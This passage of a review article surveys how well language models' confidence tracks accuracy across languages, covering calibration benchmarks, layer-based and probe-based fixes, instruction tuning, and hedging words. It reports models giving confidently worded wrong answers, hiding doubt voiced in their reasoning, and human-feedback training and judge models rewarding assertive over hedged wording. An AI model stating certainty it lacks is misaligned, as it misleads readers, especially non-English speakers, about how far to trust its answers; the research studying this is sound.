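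Results are also better in English on measures that do not use bins. In English, LLaMA3's average confidence was 68.0% when it was right and 44.2% when it was wrong, a difference of 23.8 points. In the other languages, the averages were 37.8% and 31.5%, a difference of 6.3 points.

### Too little confidence or too much

Outside English, LLaMA3 is underconfident on average, getting 41.2% of the questions right with an average confidence of 34.5%. Aya, a model designed for many languages, is overconfident in all of them, including English. Its average confidence on MMMLU was about 77%, but it got only about half the questions right. Lowering every confidence score outside English would therefore improve Aya's calibration but worsen LLaMA3's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the two patterns to differences in the models' training. They also found that LLaMA3's earlier layers often gave better-calibrated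 confidence outside English than its last layer.

Part of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from how the researchers scored it. If the probabilities of the four options summed to 1, as the researchers describe, the largest would be at least 25%. But LLaMA3's average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, which suggests that they did not rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Any probability the model gave to other tokens, such as a space before the letter, would then lower its measured confidence, even if it gave none to the other three options.

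LLaMA3 got 23.1% right on MMMLU in Chinese, which is worse than guessing, but 77% and 81% on the two Chinese versions of Belebele. Since it reads Chinese this well, its low MMMLU score may be due to trouble with the format of the exam questions. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration scores when accuracy is at or below chance. Excluding Chinese, LLaMA3's average ECE in languages other than English would still be about 22%.

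### When a low calibration error is little use

On MMMLU, LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English was in Yoruba, at 8.2%. Its accuracy was 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 29.4%. The low confidence scores correctly reflect the low accuracy, but they do little to help a reader find the right answers. Average confidence was 31.5% for right answers and 28.7% for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. In German the ECE was much worse, at 25.8%, but both the answers and the confidence scores would be more useful to a German speaker, because the model got 44.4% right and its AUROC was 0.65.

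Belebele has more extreme cases. LLaMA3 answered only 32.5% of the questions correctly in Lao, compared with 87.8% in English, but its ECE was lower in Lao (2.1%) than in English (4.0%). In Japanese, it answered 66.5% correctly with an ECE of 29.9%. Ranking languages by ECE alone would put Lao ahead of English and far ahead of Japanese.

This helps explain why the link between calibration and training data depends on the measure. Meta has not published LLaMA3's training data, so Zhou and colleagues estimated the amount of text in each language using its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Across the languages in Belebele, those with a larger share tended to have a higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.66) and a lower (better) Brier score (−0.59). The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so part of the second correlation may arise because the model knows more answers in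 languages with more text. Zhou and colleagues report no such correlation for ECE. On MMMLU, LLaMA3's average ECE was almost the same for low-resource languages (23.0%) as for high-resource ones (21.7%).

### Questions without answer options

People usually ask chatbots questions without a list of possible answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested LLaMA3 on MKQA, a set of short factual questions, in seven languages, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves step by step, in eight. They measured confidence in four ways:

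- the average probability of the tokens in the answer
- the average lead of each chosen token over the runner-up
- the probability of "true" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct
- the model's own rating from 1 to 9

Averaged over the four methods, expected calibration error (ECE) on MKQA was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in the other languages. On MGSM, it was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in the other languages.

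LLaMA3 was overconfident on the Bengali mathematics problems, although it was usually underconfident on multiple-choice questions. It solved 14% of the problems, and the expected calibration error of its average token probability was 73.3%, so its confidence must have been far above its accuracy. One reason may be that average token probability also reflects fluency, so a model can assign a high probability to the next word in a Bengali sentence even when its arithmetic is wrong.

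The true-or-false method gave a different result on MGSM, with an ECE of 11.0% in English and 12.6% in other languages. Zhou and colleagues note that they always asked the follow-up question in English, even when the problem was in another language, so the method may have hidden the difference between languages that they wanted to measure.

The MKQA results may also understate accuracy and overstate overconfidence in Japanese and Thai. A program marked an answer as correct if it contained one of the listed answers or was contained in one. Writers in both languages can spell a foreign name in several ways, so the program may have rejected some correct answers. LLaMA3's measured accuracy was 18.4% in Japanese and 52.0% in English.

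### Newer and larger models

More recently, in November 2026, Du and colleagues tested 25 openly available decision models of 26 to 57 billion parameters. Most were built on Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Developers train decision models to give a probability for each of several options, for example to choose a tool or to judge whether a request is harmful. A program then acts on the answer if its probability is above a set threshold.

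Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English, but the average drop was only 3.5 points. Confidence fell by about half as much, which left the models overconfident. Most of this overconfidence was absent in English, where average confidence was only 0.4 points above accuracy. Du and colleagues also chose a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted answers in English were right, then applied the same threshold to the other languages.

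| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%, with no warning to the user. Confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well outside English, with an average AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.89 in English.

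The effect of translating a question depends on the task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so calibration hardly changed. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points but confidence fell by only 3.3. About a fifth of the translated questions were translated for the study by machine. Machine translations tend to be easier, so the true drop in accuracy is probably somewhat larger. On human translations alone, accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

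These gaps are much smaller than those of LLaMA3, which was 20 points less accurate outside English on MMMLU. The comparison is rough because the tests and the type of model differ, but the older figures are probably a poor guide to current models in widely spoken languages.

Terranova and colleagues note that developers often withhold the token probabilities of the strongest commercial models. Researchers can still compare these models' accuracy, as *mmPISA-bench* (2026) does in 43 languages with questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that has official human translations. Its research questions concern accuracy and the length of the models' reasoning, not calibration.

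## Where the gap between languages arises, and what narrows it

A model that is less accurate in Yoruba than in English can still be well calibrated in both if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Often its confidence doesn't fall enough. Researchers have looked for the cause in the model's last layer, in the training that turns it into an assistant, and in the language in which it reasons before answering, and the right fix depends on which of these is responsible.

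### Confidence in earlier layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3). For every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same matrix to the earlier layers. Their confidence at layer ℓ is

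$$\text{Conf}_\ell(x) = \bigl[\text{softmax}(W h_\ell)\bigr]_{\hat{y}}$$

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state at that layer, *W* is the matrix and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The answer ŷ is the one the model gives at the last layer, so the method changes the confidence but not the answer. For example, if LLaMA3 answers C to a Japanese question, and C has a probability of 0.3 at the last layer and 0.5 at layer 29, a system could report 0.5 as the confidence in C.

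In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In nearly all other languages, it peaked somewhere after layer 24 and then got worse. Taking confidence from layer 29 lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi, but raised it slightly in English. The other model families and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA showed a similar pattern.

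Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt the model's output to English at the expense of other languages. Earlier studies found that representations in a model's middle layers are very similar across languages, which would help a confidence signal carry over between them. Later training also acts most directly on the output, and models trained mainly on English tended to have the largest gaps. This evidence is circumstantial, and part of the effect may come from the scoring formula, which does not rescale the probabilities of the four options to sum to 1.

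Their repair is the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), which works separately for each language:

1. Run the model on about 1,000 questions with known answers, and record its confidence at every layer.
2. Calculate the ECE of each layer, and keep the layers that do better than the last one.
3. For a new question, average the probabilities from those layers.
4. If desired, correct the average with a curve fitted to that language. One way to fit it is isotonic regression, which maps each confidence score to the accuracy observed at that level and never reverses the order of two scores.

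The table shows the results on the exam questions in MMMLU, averaged over 15 languages including English.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Last layer with isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.63 | 9.2% | 0.68 |
| Single best layer for all languages | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
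| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

LLaMA3's higher AUROC is the best evidence that its earlier layers contain information the last layer has lost. Rescaling the last layer's scores within a language could improve calibration, but it could not rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably. Aya's AUROC hardly changed, so LACE mainly corrected the size of its confidence scores. Simply applying isotonic regression to Aya's last layer did better than LACE without a correction.

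The ECE of 3.1% is also partly due to step 4. LACE used a separate curve for each language, while the last-layer baseline used one curve for all languages. A single curve cannot suit both a language in which LLaMA3 is very underconfident and one in which it is only slightly underconfident. A fairer comparison would also fit a separate curve for each language to the last layer.

LACE also made LLaMA3's calibration worse in English. On MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems, it lowered ECE from 38.4% to 19.3% outside English but raised it from 14.8% to 18.1% in English. On the short factual questions in MKQA, ECE fell from 25.7% to 21.1% outside English and rose from 15.5% to 18.2% in English. These tests used only 100 questions per language, so some of the layers Zhou and colleagues chose may have beaten the last layer by chance. A developer could avoid the higher ECE in English by keeping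 the last layer for that language.

The need for labelled questions is a greater obstacle in languages with few resources. With 500 questions per language, LACE chose nearly the same layers as with 1,000 (an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical sets), but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. Mislabelling a question's language matters less. LLaMA3's ECE rose by only 0.3 points when Zhou and colleagues gave 20% of the questions the wrong language label.

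### A probe trained in one language

If confidence signals are similar across languages, a developer might be able to learn them from French questions and use them in Polish. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. The probe first takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers, and then converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

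$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(v^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

During training, the probe learns the layer weights αₗ, which sum to 1, the list of numbers *v*, and the constant *b*. The language model does not change. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Kyriakou and colleagues trained the probe on French questions and tested it, without further training, in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They used open questions and had GPT-4.1 models judge whether the answers were right. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, with the probe applied to the hidden states at the last token of the answer. It also includes probes trained in the test language for comparison.

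| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12% | 12% |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 20% | 11% |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 24% | 11% |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 22% | 13% |

The French probe separated right from wrong answers almost as well in Spanish as a Spanish probe did. It did worse in Polish and English, though still far better than guessing. Kyriakou and colleagues found that discrimination generally fell as languages became less similar to the training language, while calibration changed less predictably. They attribute the calibration errors to differences in accuracy, since a probe trained in French learns how often the model is right in French. Accuracy differences can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3 was right as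 often in Spanish as in French and the ECE still rose by 8 points.

Calibration held up better when the probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. ECE was 14% in Spanish and 13% in Polish, but AUROC fell to 0.71 and 0.67, because the hidden state at that point contains no information about the finished answer.

The probe relied most on the middle layers, while Zhou and colleagues found the best calibration in layers nearer the end. These results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' method depends on the model's output matrix, which suits hidden states that are almost ready to be converted into text. The probe learns its own way to use the earlier states.

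A probe can predict a model's errors without measuring its uncertainty. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that accompany uncertain answers and wrong ones. Suppressing the patterns tied only to uncertainty badly damaged accuracy, while suppressing most of those tied only to errors had almost no effect. The signals that Kyriakou and colleagues' probe carries from French to Spanish may therefore indicate a likely mistake without affecting how the model chooses its answer. Readers can still use them to judge whether to trust the answer.

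### Instruction tuning

Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict text. They then usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Many of these examples are in English or other high-resource languages.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on such data and tested them on the same exam questions in up to 42 languages. The models became more confident even in languages absent from the tuning data, often with little or no gain in accuracy. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which earlier theoretical work links to poor calibration on unfamiliar data.

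They tried to prevent this with label smoothing, which changes the target that the model learns from. In ordinary training the correct token has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0, so the model can always reduce its error by becoming more confident. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target and spreads it evenly over all *K* possible tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}\right]\log P(k \mid x)$$

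The term **1**[*k* = *y*] is 1 for the correct token *y* and 0 for all others, and *P*(*k* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to token *k* after text *x*. With four possible tokens and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss rises again if the correct token's probability goes above 0.925. The smoothing applies only to the tuning data, so it needs no examples in Yoruba.

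The table shows average results on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, for models tuned on a dataset called OpenHermes.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, tuned with smoothing | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
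| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Tuning seriously damaged Gemma2-2B's calibration but did much less damage to that of the two larger models. On a harder test with up to ten options per question, tuning even lowered Mistral's ECE, from 15.0% to 13.2%. Smoothing reduced the tuned models' ECE in every combination of model, tuning data and test, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

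Tuning also worsened calibration in English, so it may add overconfidence in every language without creating much of a gap between them. The averages in the table don't show by how much smoothing reduces the gap. The Yoruba result is more direct evidence, since confidence rose there without any gain in accuracy.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that smoothing had much less effect in some settings, which they linked to the sizes of a model's hidden states and vocabulary. In the older classification models that Ahuja and colleagues studied, smoothing worked reasonably well even without training data in the test language, but adding a few examples in that language often reduced the error much further.

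Whether instruction tuning helps also depends on which kind of confidence a system uses. Terranova and colleagues compared 23 base and tuned versions of models from five families. Tuning generally made token probabilities and agreement between samples better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of confidence that the models wrote out, probably because base models are poor at following a request to state their confidence in a set format. Tuning may therefore help developers who show users a percentage written by the model.

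### Reasoning in English

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes in a different language from the question. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using human-written or human-checked multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. The quality of the estimates depended more on the language of the reasoning than on the language of the question. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed.

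Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models understand low-resource languages fairly well but become unreliable when they have to write in them. Podolak and Verma's *Read Your Own Mind* may help explain why. They found that DeepSeek R1-32B was overconfident when it gave its answer first and its confidence afterwards. Making it reason at length before answering made its written confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. They think the reasoning lets the model explore other possible answers. If so, a model that writes poor Swahili may explore fewer of them in Swahili than in English.

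Models still misunderstand some questions. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was unsure what a Swahili question meant, considered several readings and then answered incorrectly. Reasoning in English would not have helped if the model had already misread the question.

Another remedy is to translate the question. According to *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), translating more of the input into English can raise accuracy, but it can also make calibration less stable and cause the two languages to interfere with each other.

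English may not always be the best helper language either. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), models criticised their proposed answers in several languages related to the question's language, then used the criticism to decide whether to answer. This improved on other methods by up to 9.2% for low-resource languages.

In Alfarano and colleagues' tests, estimating uncertainty from token probabilities worked best for smaller models, and using the model's stated confidence worked best for larger ones. This may explain why Terranova and colleagues, whose models had at most 32 billion parameters, found percentages written by the model to be the worst calibrated of the methods they tried. Alfarano and colleagues also analysed where to set the confidence threshold below which a system should decline to answer.

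### How the explanations fit together

According to both the last-layer explanation and the language-of-reasoning explanation, the model processes the question reasonably well but loses information about its own reliability as it turns the result into text. In Zhou and colleagues' main test, however, the model had to produce only a single letter, with no reasoning, and the gap was still large. Difficulty writing long passages in a low-resource language therefore can't be the only cause.

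Instruction tuning might make the last layer favour English, in which case those two explanations would describe the same problem. Researchers could test this by comparing the layers of one model before and after tuning. If the base model's last layer were already worse than its earlier layers in Hindi, tuning could not be the cause.

Two findings about Llama-3.1-8B are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found that tuning made the model overconfident, while Zhou and colleagues found Meta's own tuned version underconfident in most languages other than English. Both used translations of the same English exam, and the two versions had similar accuracy, at 44% and 43%, but the average ECE was 7% in one study and 22% in the other. The studies differed in tuning data, languages and scoring. Huang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1, which Zhou and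 colleagues apparently did not do. Some of the miscalibration that LACE corrects in LLaMA3 could therefore come from how Zhou and colleagues measured confidence, although this would not readily explain the improvement in AUROC.

The repairs also require different levels of access to the model. Only those who train the model can use label smoothing, and LACE and the probe need access to its hidden states. Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it to reason in English, including users of commercial models whose internals are secret. A developer with full access could combine all of these methods, since they act at different stages.

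### What a reader loses when the reasoning is in English

A Swahili speaker who can't read English may get a more reliable confidence score when the model reasons in English, but can't check the reasoning. If the model has misunderstood a word in the question, the reader is the person best placed to notice, but the mistake is in a language they don't know.

Many readers would miss doubt that a model expresses only in its reasoning, because they see only the final answer. In the Swahili example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, the model expressed doubt about the wording in its reasoning, then gave a confident answer that didn't mention it. To convey that doubt, the model would have to state in its final answer, in the reader's language, how it had understood the question and which part it was unsure of, since even a perfect Swahili translation of the original answer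 would leave this out.

The written reasoning may also be most useful as a check in the languages where the fewest people examine it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of four models on parallel questions in eight languages that measured how much their answers depended on the reasoning they wrote. On questions that required knowledge, more answers depended on it in lower-resource languages, apparently because the models could recall the answer directly less often. Questions that mainly required reasoning showed no such trend. If the same holds when the reasoning is in English, someone who asks a factual question in Yoruba has more to gain from reading the steps than someone who asks it in English, but is less likely to be able to read them.

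## How models' words of certainty vary by language

In early tests in English, the wording of a model's answer was a poor guide to how likely the answer was to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models on 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 prompts. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any words expressing certainty or uncertainty. When the models were prompted to express their certainty, about 65% of answers did.

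Averaged over every prompt except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Answers with boosters were right more often than answers with hedges (53% versus 32%), but almost half of those with boosters were still wrong.

Newer models seem to hedge more without being asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. Hedging was still a weak warning of error (AUROC 0.56) because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so the model had to ask or guess. When models guessed, they were wrong 52% of the time, yet only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

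A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured the model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. The internal confidence of a marker *E* is then the average over the *S* sentences that contain it:

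$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \text{conf}(s_i)$$

If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its value is the average, 0.7. Liu and Cohan calculated these values on one set of questions and used them to predict the model's confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same test and 0.26 on questions from a different test.

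Most models' markers kept a fairly consistent order of confidence from one test to another, largely because unhedged sentences had higher confidence. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A reader could therefore learn something from whether the model hedged, but much less from its choice between "probably" and "possibly".

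### Why models avoid hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, but the version trained on human feedback used more boosters.

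The researchers then examined an open reward model and the human choices it was trained on. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of a reply, so the answer's content could not affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with boosters 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86.

In direct comparisons, people chose plain texts slightly more often than texts with boosters, and texts with hedges least often. Boosters appeared in 2.72% of the texts they chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, while hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%. So the human bias was against expressing doubt, not towards boosters. The differences are small, and the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways. In the researchers' own tests, hedged answers were right much less often than boosted ones.

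Before this training, models may hedge more, but not especially on unfamiliar questions. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had received no human feedback: GPT-2 models in English, the rinna models in Japanese and a model trained on Classical Chinese. None hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The Classical Chinese model used markers of uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones.

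The largest GPT-2 model assigned much lower probabilities to invented history than to real history, but its wording was no more doubtful. The Japanese test had only five questions of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results suggest these models hedged where similar text would contain a hedge, whether or not they had the information. If larger base models do the same, many of the hedges that human feedback removes were already poor warnings.

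### Confident answers in six languages

In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 trivia questions, without answer options, in Amharic, Dutch, English, German, Hindi and Spanish. One native speaker per language corrected the machine-translated questions, then judged whether each answer was right and whether it sounded confident.

| Language | Answers judged confident | Answers judged correct |
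|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 83% |
| German | 99% | 78% |
| Dutch | 99% | 74% |
| Spanish | 98% | 70% |
| Hindi | 100% | 13% |
| Amharic | 28% | 1% |

Hindi is the clearest case of the model not adjusting its wording to its accuracy. The model got far fewer answers right in Hindi than in English, but the annotator found no doubt expressed in any of the Hindi answers. The figure for Amharic is low because the other 72% of answers were unintelligible, not because the model was cautious.

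The annotators' other two confidence labels were "expresses uncertainty" and "admits ignorance", so they presumably counted plain answers as confident. The figures therefore show that GPT-3.5 almost never hedged, but not that it often used boosters. Its token probabilities were weakly to moderately related to correctness in every language except Hindi. In those languages, the probabilities gave some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the wording of the answers rarely reflected it.

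About 19% of the answers to Hindi questions were in English, and 44% of these were correct. A Hindi speaker who also read English could have judged accuracy better from the switch to English than from anything in the wording.

### Which markers models choose when asked

Since models add so few markers on their own, Rathi and colleagues prompted them to include markers. They took 7,494 exam questions from a hand-checked Japanese translation of an English test and used Google Translate to produce French, German and Mandarin versions. They then tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

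Each prompt contained ten worked examples in the language being tested, and the example questions were the same in every language. Five examples ended with a confident comment, such as "I'm sure it's A", and five with a doubtful one, such as "It might be B". To find natural phrases, the researchers asked ten crowdworkers per language to write five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty, and used the most common ones.

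Three annotators per language rated the phrases that GPT-4o produced on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers classed ratings of 1 or 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as strong, and assigned each phrase the majority class. For the Llama models, they trained classifiers to imitate the annotators.

Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Boosters made up 80% of its markers in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow the norms linguists have reported for each language.

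### Are these local norms?

The design gives this conclusion some support. Every prompt had equal numbers of confident and doubtful examples, and the questions were parallel, so the contrast between Japanese and Mandarin cannot come from unbalanced prompts or different topics.

But GPT-4o often left out the marker, and Rathi and colleagues excluded those replies. It included a marker in 89% of replies in French, 77% in Japanese, 55% in German, 29% in English and only 23% in Mandarin. When all replies are counted, boosters appeared in roughly 29% of German replies, 19% of Mandarin ones and 12% of English ones, so Mandarin no longer ranks first. The difference in hedging between Japanese and English remains large, with hedges in about 45% of all Japanese replies and 1% of English ones.

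The Japanese figure depends more on how the annotators separated weak from moderate. They classed *to omou* ("I think") as weak, while the French and German annotators classed *je pense que* and *ich denke, dass* as moderate. Most of GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedges ended in *to omou*. If these had counted as moderate, Japanese would look much more like French. Similarly, the German annotators classed *wahrscheinlich* ("probably") as weak, while the French annotators classed its equivalent, *probablement*, as moderate.

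The Japanese annotators may have been right that *to omou* is weaker than *je pense que*, in which case GPT-4o's Japanese answers do sound less certain to Japanese readers. But the model could produce this result by writing "I think" equally often in Japanese and French, without adjusting to how much Japanese speakers hedge.

Agreement between annotators was also limited, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed most about whether a marker was moderate or strong, and the 80% figure for Mandarin depends on that distinction. Rathi and colleagues attribute the low Mandarin score to the shortage of hedges, which annotators agreed on more easily.

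The example phrases in the prompt are another possible cause. If the Japanese crowdworkers suggested milder expressions than the German crowdworkers did, GPT-4o could have copied the difference. This would still reflect how Japanese speakers express themselves, but it would come from ten crowdworkers rather than from what the model had learned. Timing may matter too, because the researchers collected the Mandarin replies in February 2025 and the others in September 2024.

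Rathi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with patterns from published linguistic studies. They describe these patterns as well documented and robust, but some of the studies they cite cover only scientific or popular science writing. A more direct test of the claim would be to ask native speakers the same questions in the same format and compare their markers with the model's. Rathi and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that habits of confident English may carry over into a model's other languages.

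### How often a booster accompanies a wrong answer

The overconfidence rate was lowest in English. The table compares it with GPT-4o's error rate on the exam questions as a whole.

| Language | Wrong answers overall | Wrong answers among those with a booster |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | about 18% |

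Much of the difference in overconfidence between languages may come from accuracy. GPT-4o's error rate was 3 to 5 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English, and 4 to 7 points higher in answers with a booster. Even if it had used boosters the same way in every language, its overconfidence rate would still have been higher outside English. Whatever the cause, a Mandarin speaker who trusts a booster is more likely to accept a wrong answer than an English speaker who does.

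A high share of boosters doesn't necessarily mean a high overconfidence rate. German and Japanese had similar overconfidence rates, although GPT-4o's markers were much stronger in German. The rate is based only on answers with boosters, so it doesn't show how many such answers a reader will see.

GPT-4o's answers that contained boosters (words of certainty) were wrong less often than its average answer in all five languages, so its boosters were at least somewhat informative. This was not true of Llama, whose 70-billion-parameter model got 65.5% of all its German answers wrong and 66.4% of those with a booster. The smaller version got 23% right in German, slightly worse than guessing. Meta lists German as a supported language, so the model may have had trouble with the format of the test as well as with the questions.

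### Hedges compared with numbers

Terranova and colleagues gave each phrase a range of probabilities instead of sorting phrases into weak, moderate and strong. They tested 23 open models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. For each question they collected token probabilities, agreement between ten samples, a written percentage and a hedge.

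To score a hedge that no one had rated, a program compared it with phrases that native speakers had. It converted each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the seven most similar rated phrases and averaged their ratings, giving more weight to closer matches. The weight of phrase *j* is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j/0.03}}{\sum_{k=1}^{7} e^{s_k/0.03}}$$

where *s*ⱼ is its similarity to the new phrase. A phrase with a similarity of 0.95 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.92. If those were the only two, with ratings of 0.3 and 0.5, the new phrase would get 0.35. When Terranova and colleagues tested the program on rated phrases that they had held back, its estimate of the average rating was off by 0.075 on average.

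Written percentages were the worst calibrated of the four, and hedges did somewhat better. With both, models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time on average. More often, their confidence was too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of quality.

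Asking for a hedge also made the model's internal confidence, as measured by its token probabilities, less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, and 0.28 when it asked for a letter and a hedge and included five examples. A developer who asks for a hedge may therefore worsen the calibration of the confidence that the hedge is supposed to express.

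English was the best calibrated language on average, but its lead in discrimination, meaning how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was less consistent. Discrimination was significantly better in English than in French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not significantly better than in German or Hindi.

The effect of language on calibration depended on how the researchers obtained the models' confidence. For written percentages, differences in calibration mostly followed differences in accuracy. For hedges written without examples, language still had a strong effect after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Models may choose hedges less well in some languages. The effect could also come from the readers, because each hedge's score depends on ratings in its own language, such as Japanese or Hindi.

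Written percentages showed significant differences between languages in only 10 of 84 comparisons, against 46 for token probabilities. This does not show that percentages work more equally well across languages, because their scores varied so much from model to model that a real gap between two languages would have been hard to detect.

Instruction tuning improved models' hedges and written percentages, as described earlier, but Terranova and colleagues' prompts required a hedge or a number. The result need not contradict the finding that human feedback makes models sound too sure, because a tuned model can be better at stating its confidence when asked and still leave it out of an ordinary answer.

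### How automated judges can reward assertive wording

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. A judge model can reproduce the bias against hedges even if it never marks a hedged answer as wrong. Suppose a model in training writes both "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra". If the judge always picks the first in comparisons like this, the model learns to drop the hedge, whether its internal confidence is 0.95 or 0.4.

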